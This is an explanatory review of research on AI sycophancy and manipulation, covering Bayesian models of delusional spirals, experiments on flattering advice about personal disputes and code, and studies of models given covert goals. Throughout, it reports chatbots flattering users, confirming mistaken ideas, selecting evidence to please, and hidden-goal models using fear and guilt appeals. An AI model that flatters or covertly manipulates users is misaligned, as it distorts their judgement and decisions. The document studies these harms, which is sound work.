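Knowing about flattery helped a great deal, but it helped least against moderate flattery because that is hard to detect. Suppose an undecided user voices each opinion half the time. An impartial bot will support what she says in about 50% of its replies. A bot that flatters 90% of the time will support her in 95%, which soon looks suspicious. One that flatters 30% of the time will support her in 65%, and she could hear nearly that much agreement from an impartial bot if she had mostly been voicing the right answer. So she keeps learning from its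 replies, including some she should ignore. With an extreme flatterer, she stops listening and her confidence stays near 50%, so she avoids the delusion but learns little about vaccines.

The informed user was more likely to spiral with a flattering bot that stated only true facts than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the bot selects true facts. A bot that always flatters and can invent facts never contradicts her, but one limited to true facts sometimes has to, which makes it look impartial. Its facts are also still informative, so she has good reason to keep listening.

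Economists have known for some time that a persuader can influence people who fully understand the persuader's methods. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge. Thirty of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without further evidence, she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. To win the most convictions, he designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, but each of the 60 implicated defendants is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she convicts them all.

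The prosecutor is trying to get convictions, while the chatbot has no such goal. But the judge's case also shows that persuasion can't make an informed reasoner overconfident, even when it changes her decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis depends on the fact that a Bayesian's average belief after seeing the evidence must equal her belief beforehand. In the example, the judge thinks 60% of defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and is certain that the rest are innocent, which averages to the original 30%.

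A similar limit applies to the informed chatbot user. Her confidence is well calibrated across the range of bots she considers possible, so when she first becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Averaged over all rates of flattery, then, at most about 1% of her conversations can turn into catastrophic spirals, though the risk may be higher at particular rates. The unsuspecting user has no such protection, because she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. The paper's title is accurate, but most of the harm in its simulations came from this mistaken assumption, which even perfect reasoning can't correct if the user never questions it.

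Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". They also note that journalists documented two men who kept spiraling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery. Real users may find it harder than the ideal reasoner to act on such a suspicion.

### When only some listeners are careful

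An audience normally includes both trusting and suspicious people. Long before chatbots, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied a speaker, such as a financial analyst, who addresses such a mixture. The analyst knows that a share is worth *x* but wants clients, on average, to value it at *x* + *b*. A fraction *α* of clients believe whatever they hear, and the rest know how the analyst inflates valuations and correct for it. The analyst therefore reports

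*x* + *b* / *α*.

Suppose the analyst wants the average valuation to be $10 too high. If half of the clients are credulous, the analyst exaggerates by $20. If only one in ten is credulous, the analyst exaggerates by $100. Careful clients subtract the exaggeration and lose nothing, but the analyst deceives each credulous client more when fewer clients are credulous.

Teaching some people to discount flattery could therefore make things worse for everyone else if developers adjusted an assistant to keep its average effect the same, though there is no evidence that developers do this. The analyst model also makes discounting unrealistically easy, because careful clients know exactly how much to subtract. Unlike the analyst, an assistant can speak to each person separately, as Williams and colleagues' model did when it singled out gullible users.

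### Evidence drawn from the user's own idea

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) offers a second model, which allows any number of possible beliefs. A user has some initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis that fits it, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore her hypothesis and give her examples drawn from the real world. With enough of them, she would come to favour whichever hypothesis best matched reality. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her the kind of examples she would see if her hypothesis were true, and she takes them for independent evidence.

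Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses users might pick and the examples they might receive, these conversations leave beliefs where they started. If *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ the initial evidence and *d*₁ the chatbot's example, then

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Suppose 1,000 users are undecided between hypotheses A and B, and an example favours the true hypothesis 60% of the time. Half the users suggest A to a chatbot and half suggest B. Whichever hypothesis is true, the chatbot gives 300 of those who suggest A an example that favours A and 200 an example that favours B, and it does the reverse for those who suggest B. Overall, 500 users move to 60% confidence in A and 500 move to 40%, so their average confidence stays at 50%.

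Individual users still change their minds, however, and each becomes surer of one hypothesis as the examples accumulate. In the long run, the share of users who become sure of A equals the probability they gave it at the start. A user who initially gives a false idea a 30% probability has a 30% chance of ending up convinced of it, without having learned anything about whether it is true.

The researchers tested this with 557 people recruited online, using a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of a rule such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences.

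For some participants, the chatbot chose sequences that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. For others, it chose sequences that did not fit their guess but obeyed the rule, such as 2, 8, 14. A third group saw random even numbers, and a fourth used a chatbot that had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
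|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The effect on confidence is well established, and people shown confirming sequences became more confident even when they failed to find the rule. The evidence on whether people found the rule is weaker. The difference between those shown confirming sequences (8.4% found it) and those shown contradicting ones (14.1%) could be due to chance, and the ordinary chatbot's worse result than the contradicting one was only narrowly statistically significant. The fivefold advantage of random sequences over the ordinary chatbot is much clearer. Participants who saw random sequences were the most likely to quit before giving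 a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those shown confirming sequences), which may have affected the confidence figures.

A fifth group used a chatbot told to praise them enthusiastically, with no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise therefore didn't seem to make discovery less likely than with the ordinary chatbot. The examples people saw mattered more. Batista and Griffiths suggest that chatbots may choose confirming examples because they are trained to win approval, or more simply because they tend to treat a guess as a request to illustrate it.

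### Other sources and outside checks

The users in both models learn only from the chatbot, never from friends or by looking things up. We can use Chandra and colleagues' numbers to estimate how much outside information a user would need. Suppose an unsuspecting user is nearly certain of the false answer, and a bot that can make things up flatters her half the time. About 70% of its messages will support her, so every ten messages will include about four more for her answer than against it. Ten random facts from elsewhere would offset only two of those four, so she would need two outside facts for every message from the bot to stop her confidence from growing.

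A decisive check works much faster. If an expert is 100 times as likely to reject a claim when it is false as when it is true, one rejection cancels more than 11 of the assistant's confirmations. So a user can spiral only if they don't consult such sources or don't believe them.

Users who do check may still affect how companies train their assistants. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its assistant to seem as reliable on the user's topic as its advertising promises. Agreement earns no reward. An honest assistant combines what the user expects with its own evidence:

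answer = expectation + *β* × (evidence − expectation),

where *β* is closer to 1 for a more reliable assistant. Suppose the bakery owner from Section 1 expects 300 customers a day and the assistant's evidence points to 100. With *β* at 0.9, the honest answer is 120. With *β* at 0.5, it is 200. Bold answers are therefore a sign of reliability, and a weaker assistant can look better by exaggerating, perhaps by answering 170.

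If the user checks every answer equally often, the company's best policy is still to exaggerate, though by less. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy makes some answers sycophantic, because answers close to her expectations get less scrutiny. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy. The result is theoretical and assumes that the company can find its best policy and that users know that policy. It suggests that people who check only the answers they dislike may encourage flattery even when the assistant isn't trained on approval.

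In the models, each message also counts as new evidence. A careful reader would count a rephrased argument only once, so 12 agreeable replies may contain far fewer than 12 confirmations. Chandra and colleagues' model has only two answers, so any message that weakens one must strengthen the other, but a real user could settle on something in between.

Nobody knows what value of *π* best describes a real assistant. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on a test of several leading models. Batista and Griffiths cite a lower figure from the same test, in which models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. Neither number measures how often an assistant selects evidence to please a user.

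Transcripts give some support for a feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking in conversations with chatbots. Their statistical model fitted the messages better when it allowed the chatbot's statements to influence the user's, as well as the reverse. This doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions, since something else could have influenced both sides. The strongest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues leave this out. Their simulated bot reacts only to the user's latest opinion, so it may understate how persistent a real chatbot can be.

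### What happened when people made decisions

The most direct challenge to both models comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment on 1,510 American adults. Each participant received ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making some of their decisions, they chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the chats should have widened the gap between those leaning in opposite directions.

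The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But the gap between the two sides narrowed, from about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat to 0.81 with one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. People also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the experimenters told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared. Flattery pulled people towards their original views, but even the stronger version didn't push the two sides further apart than they were without a chat.

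Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and discount it, much as the careful clients discount the analyst's inflated valuation. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least once a week, which fits this explanation but is only suggestive, since regular users may differ in other ways. The chatbot also gave people reasons to doubt their view, which the ordinary chatbot in the number puzzle rarely did. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, so even someone who didn't discount flattery could learn from it.

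The experiment is good evidence that ordinary advice doesn't usually make people more extreme, and the chatbot was about as slanted as 102 other models the researchers tested. However, an average can improve while a few people are harmed, and the chats were too short to test for a long spiral, since the chatbot typically sent only four or five messages. In Chandra and colleagues' model, five confirmations in a row would take an undecided, unsuspecting user to 88% confidence, well short of the 99% that counts as catastrophic.

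## What does flattery from an AI system do to people's judgement?

Conlon and Schwardmann gave people tasks such as estimating a tax bill, in which few would have had much personal stake. People also bring assistants their quarrels with partners, relatives and friends, where they may badly want to hear that they behaved well and nobody can look up the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on this kind of advice, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often assistants take the user's side, then tested how this affects people.

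### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. One set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

| Messages | Approval by people | Average approval by the models |
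|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 forum posts by people judged to be in the wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions | Not measured | 47% |

For the forum posts, each model had to choose one of the forum's two verdicts. For the other sets, an AI judge labelled the replies, and the percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's actions. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

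The paper says that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported them as "49 percent more likely" to do so. But the figure is a difference in percentage points, apparently the average of the 48-point gap on requests for advice and the 51-point gap on forum posts. In relative terms, the models approved more than twice as often as people on requests for advice. A relative increase can't be calculated for the forum posts, because people's approval rate there was 0%.

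The size of the gap also depends on which replies count. In the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, 57% to 86% of replies to requests for advice, depending on the model, took no clear side, so the researchers left them out. The preprint's counts imply that the models explicitly approved in about 25% of all their replies, compared with 12% for people. That is about twice as often, but a gap of only 13 percentage points.

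The forum result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The forum had condemned every poster in the set, so a model that answered at random would also have cleared about half of them. The result shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not, on its own, that they favoured the user. The study also took the forum's verdict from the top comment alone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit has its own norms, and they report similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. Reddit also supplied the human answers to all but 39 of the requests for advice, so the comparison is mostly with popular comments by strangers, who may be blunter than friends.

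### Advice about a quarrel

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. In one dispute, a guest tells the family about a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. GPT-4o had taken the poster's side in all four disputes. Some participants read a reply that also took the poster's side, and others read one that agreed with the forum.

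In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. To take part, they had to remember a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases. The flattering version was not unusually flattering. Given the same conversations, ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved of users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering version's than to the critical version's.

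Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table compares the people who received flattery with those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
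| The participant's own dispute, in a live conversation | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the experiment with live conversations, perhaps because people already had settled views of their own disputes. That experiment was also the most realistic of the three, so its figures are the best guide to ordinary use.

In a study by Cheng and colleagues, some participants imagined a dispute, read an AI system's reply about it, and then wrote a message to the other person involved. Of those who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

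People nevertheless trusted the flattering assistant more than the critical one. In the live conversations, they rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They also rated the quality of its answers more highly, so a developer who trained on such ratings would reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

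A neutral tone did not remove the effect. In the first experiment, some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine, but this made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not help either. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it, but flattery swayed them about as much either way.

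Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by focusing people's attention on themselves. In the live conversations, the flattering assistant was much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People also seemed not to recognise that it was biased. In their written comments, 7% of those who received flattery described the assistant as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who did not.

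### What the comparison leaves open

Participants who didn't receive flattery were told, however politely, that they had behaved badly. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of approval and criticism, and the experiments can't separate them. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports an additional experiment that did use a neutral assistant. In it, 1,099 people considered conflicts with other people. After one conversation, those with a sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those with a neutral one, and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism from the comparison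 assistant in the *Science* paper could account for much of the difference reported there. The results don't contradict each other, though, because the two papers measured different things, and a neutral reply may itself have felt like approval.

It is also hard to say whether flattery made people's judgement worse in the live conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous disputes and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But it is worrying that people moved towards the assistant's verdict, since the experimenters' instructions determined that verdict regardless of what the participant had done.

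Another weakness is that participants only stated their intentions, and nobody checked whether the flattered group really apologised less. Conlon and Schwardmann did observe decisions, and their chats brought opposing sides closer together, but their participants weren't defending their own past behaviour.

Outside experts have mostly accepted the main finding and questioned how widely it applies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, the computer scientist Mikel Galar calls the evidence solid but wants the experiments repeated with more diverse people and in more situations. All participants were English speakers in the United States, and ideas about when to apologise differ between cultures.

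### Three weeks of advice

People who use an assistant for personal advice usually return to it. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

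All three assistants used GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, while the challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. To make the neutral version, the researchers had to remove validating language from GPT-4o's ordinary replies. None of the assistants remembered earlier conversations.

Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among people with the sycophantic assistant than among those with the neutral one. This is a small effect (d = 0.19). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would lean more towards AI about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

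According to the paper's summary, users became "nearly as likely" to seek advice from sycophantic AI as from those close to them. That is accurate, but people with the neutral assistant scored only 0.37 points lower. Regular use of any assistant may explain part of this result. A comparison with the group that had no assistant can't show whether this is so, because the weekly question asked about the participant's own chatbot.

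Feeling understood by the assistant statistically accounted for 59% of the shift, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good after them for 34%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because these explanations overlap. They may not reflect cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not the feelings, and something else could have affected both how understood people felt and whom they turned to. Greater certainty did not explain the shift, and people with the sycophantic assistant were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, by contrast, confirming examples made people surer of their guesses.

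People who used the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant made friends and family seem worse by comparison. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected it to take a little more effort to make someone close to them understand, and were more likely to feel they had already discussed the problem enough.

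The sycophantic assistant didn't make people less willing to admit they might be wrong, or lead them to rate themselves more highly against the average person. The evidence on the second point conflicts. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments on political topics such as gun control and abortion, each with more than 1,000 people, and reports that sycophantic chatbots did raise people's opinion of themselves. The results may differ because arguing about politics flatters people's intelligence more than talking about their sleep does.

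### Misconceptions in technical work

Unlike most disputes between people, faulty computer code has a correct answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a chatbot that corrected misconceptions. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, so the chatbots had something to agree or disagree with.

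Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same information about which of the student's ideas were mistaken. They performed about equally well on general computer science questions and on students' questions that contained no misconception. When a question did contain one, the sycophantic chatbot tended to support the mistaken idea and help the student pursue it.

On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. They asked both chatbots a similar share of misguided questions and relied on both to a similar extent, but they spent about 47% of their time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. One student, who later said "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", spent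 several rounds fixing code unrelated to the real problem after the chatbot confirmed their mistaken idea.

The sycophantic chatbot did not increase the number of false beliefs students held. Their confidence in false beliefs fell after using the correcting chatbot but hardly changed after using the sycophantic one. The harm was mainly that students missed a chance to learn, and it was smaller among those who used chatbots often. Correction didn't always work. One student insisted that a program had a different problem from the one the chatbot had correctly identified, ignored its advice and then rated the chatbot unreliable.

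The experiment was small, and results varied enormously between students. The correcting chatbot was also better than most real ones, because a hidden first step compared the student's ideas with a list of the planted mistakes. Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence that agreement can ruin people's work on a task with a measurable result. The experiments on quarrels could measure only how people felt about their own conduct.

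### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. People tend to prefer agreement when they discuss personal problems. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their assistants without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

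People who choose an agreeable chatbot may give up some of the benefits of being challenged. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes an experiment by Braiden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with an agreeable chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the agreeable chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

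Hall and Hart take the longer messages as a sign of greater mental effort. That is plausible, but people who meet disagreement also have more to explain, and they can write a longer defence without reconsidering their view. The ordinary model had much the same effects on enjoyment and effort as the agreeable one, so people who never ask for flattery probably have a similar experience.

People may dislike opposition more than they value agreement. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust rating of 5.49 to a chatbot that presented both sides, 5.17 to one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 to one that opposed it. Developers therefore have an alternative to flattering users or criticizing them. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between flattering, neutral and critical assistants, most chose the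 flattering one.

### When people notice the flattery

People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a questionnaire about how sycophantic a chatbot seems, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. Bo and colleagues asked their students only whether they had noticed any differences between the two chatbots. Seven of the 24 described anything related to sycophancy, and half noticed no difference. Some of those who noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. The students may also have missed the sycophancy because they were concentrating on the code and the chatbot agreed with them without praising them heavily.

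Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that began by describing benefits and risks. It then either continued to present both sides or came round to the participant's opinion. In each case, it was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7:

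| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Came round to the participant's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Sun and Wang found that agreeing with users made a complimentary chatbot seem less sincere but a neutral one seem more sincere, and their statistical analysis links greater perceived sincerity to greater trust. Several people compared the chatbot that both praised and agreed with them to a "yes man". One man noticed that the neutral chatbot was agreeing with him, but put this down to the quality of his arguments. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun concludes that people can often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect a chatbot that quietly adapts its opinions to theirs.

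The evidence for this pattern is modest. The combined effect of tone and agreement only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and participants saw little difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Praise by itself also increased trust, because it made the chatbot seem more like a person. People's opinions of self-driving cars did not change overall.

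However, the *Science* paper reports a similar result from its first experiment, in which flattery raised people's trust in the assistant's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded like a machine, but hardly at all when it sounded like a friend. Tone therefore affected how much people trusted the flattering assistant, though it didn't reliably change how much the flattery swayed them.

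Flattery can also backfire when it involves an obvious factual error. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, some participants used a model that agreed with false statements to match the user's apparent beliefs. They relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, whereas trust rose in the comparison group. Flattery can be easier to detect when it involves a factual error than when it consists of a generous view of someone's behaviour.

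Some regular users have worked out their own tests for flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user proposed deliberately bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked several systems the same question, watched for contradictions or pretended to be somebody else. The researchers searched an enthusiasts' forum for posts about flattery, so these users are probably much more alert to it than most.

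People who know that AI systems flatter them may still be swayed by it in a particular conversation. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the *Science* paper, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't realise that this is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Some people also want the flattery. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support.

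## How far can an assistant with other aims move its users?

Flattery mostly strengthens views that users already hold. If developers rewarded an assistant for sales, or for the time people spend with it, training could instead teach it to steer people towards choices they hadn't been considering. If the company behind the bakery owner's assistant rewarded it for loan applications, it might follow its praise for her plan with a recommended lender and a warning that interest rates were about to rise.

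Researchers measure the propensity of an assistant with other aims, which is how often it tries to manipulate people (for example, by exaggerating a danger), and its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or actions as a result. A salesman who pressures every customer but rarely makes a sale has a high propensity and a low efficacy.

In most efficacy experiments, researchers instructed the model to persuade. The results therefore show what a system with misaligned aims could do to its users, but not how often ordinary training produces such aims. The experiments on gameable feedback in Section 3 addressed that question more directly.

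### A model with only a goal

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both quantities for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from their employer, Google DeepMind. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic in one of three ways, and then gave it again.

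Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The rest read arguments on a set of cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading one-sided arguments.

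In the policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects. The funds and supplements were made up, but the researchers also asked people to act on their choice, sometimes by giving up or risking part of their bonus for taking part.

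| What people did | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
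| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The switching percentages include only people who started on the other side. The differences in donations and payments for supplements could be due to chance.

The model with only a goal is the closest of the three to an assistant with benign misalignment, because it had an aim that its users didn't know about but no instructions to frighten them or make them feel guilty. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies still contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 30.3% for the model told to use them. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an outside group.

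The researchers also had the model talk to simulated participants, which let them test it with no goal except helping the participant decide. Manipulative tactics appeared in only 1.9% of its replies in that condition, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. The covert goal alone made the tactics more than ten times as common. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge identified the tactics. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it matched people's labels only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases.

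In policy and finance, the model given only a goal changed almost as many minds as the one instructed to manipulate. People also misread its aims, which is a form of misplaced alignment trust. In the finance experiments, they gave it an average of 3.8 out of 5 on whether its main priority was to help them reach the best decision for themselves, when its instructions were to promote one of the funds.

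### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

In the policy experiments, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four measured outcomes reliably changed. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to manipulate and how well its manipulation works need separate tests.

Some of the extra tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have resorted to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone. Ordinary arguments may also have caused most of the changes of mind, with or without the tactics. The researchers' measure of efficacy counts any change of mind, including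 one that follows from a good argument.

The conclusion is less secure outside politics, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Instructions to manipulate made the model more persuasive in health, where 55% of people switched supplements, compared with 41% when the model was given only a goal. In finance, the instructions made it more persuasive with people who already leaned towards the promoted fund, 49% of whom became much more committed to it, compared with 42% when the model was given only a goal.

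The models influenced people most in finance and least in health, where the model given only a goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation helped people with the technical details of investing, whereas safety training may have made the model's answers on medical subjects stiff. People found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

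In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to commit money, although fewer of them became firmer in their views. A company that tested its assistant only on American voters could therefore misjudge its effect on Indian patients.

The experiments gave people little opportunity to check what they heard. The researchers invented the organisations in the policy experiments and prevented participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. In DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

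### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested the effect of hidden aims in more ordinary conversations. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom choose a practical question, such as one about their career, money or relationships, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds.

For some participants, the researchers gave the model a hidden incentive to serve its owner, for example by making the user dependent on the model, promoting sponsored products or collecting private details. For others, the hidden incentive was to benefit the user, for example by pointing out cheaper options or encouraging them to seek support offline. The remaining participants got advice from a model with no hidden incentive. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with a related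 statement, from 0 to 100.

| Hidden incentive | Average shift, no personal information | Average shift, with personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 points | +10.4 points |
| Helpful | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |
| None | +3.5 points | −0.5 points |

A positive number means people moved in the intended direction. Giving the model a profile of the user's circumstances, values and personality made no reliable difference.

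Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the helpful statements, which would have left them little room to move, so the results don't show that bad advice is inherently more persuasive than good advice. The results for the separate groups are a better guide than the overall effect of hidden incentives, which was small (d = 0.20) but combines people who moved by about 10 points with people who hardly moved. The published overall average of 5.8 points is also hard to reconcile with the four groups in the table, which average about 4.2.

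The researchers then asked four language models to predict how far each person would move, based on the conversation and the person's starting view. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, which is better than chance but of little use for predicting an individual's shift. The best model's root-mean-square error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average shift for everyone. The paper's abstract says that models underestimate the shifts, but in the detailed results GPT-4o underestimated them while Gemini and Llama overestimated them.

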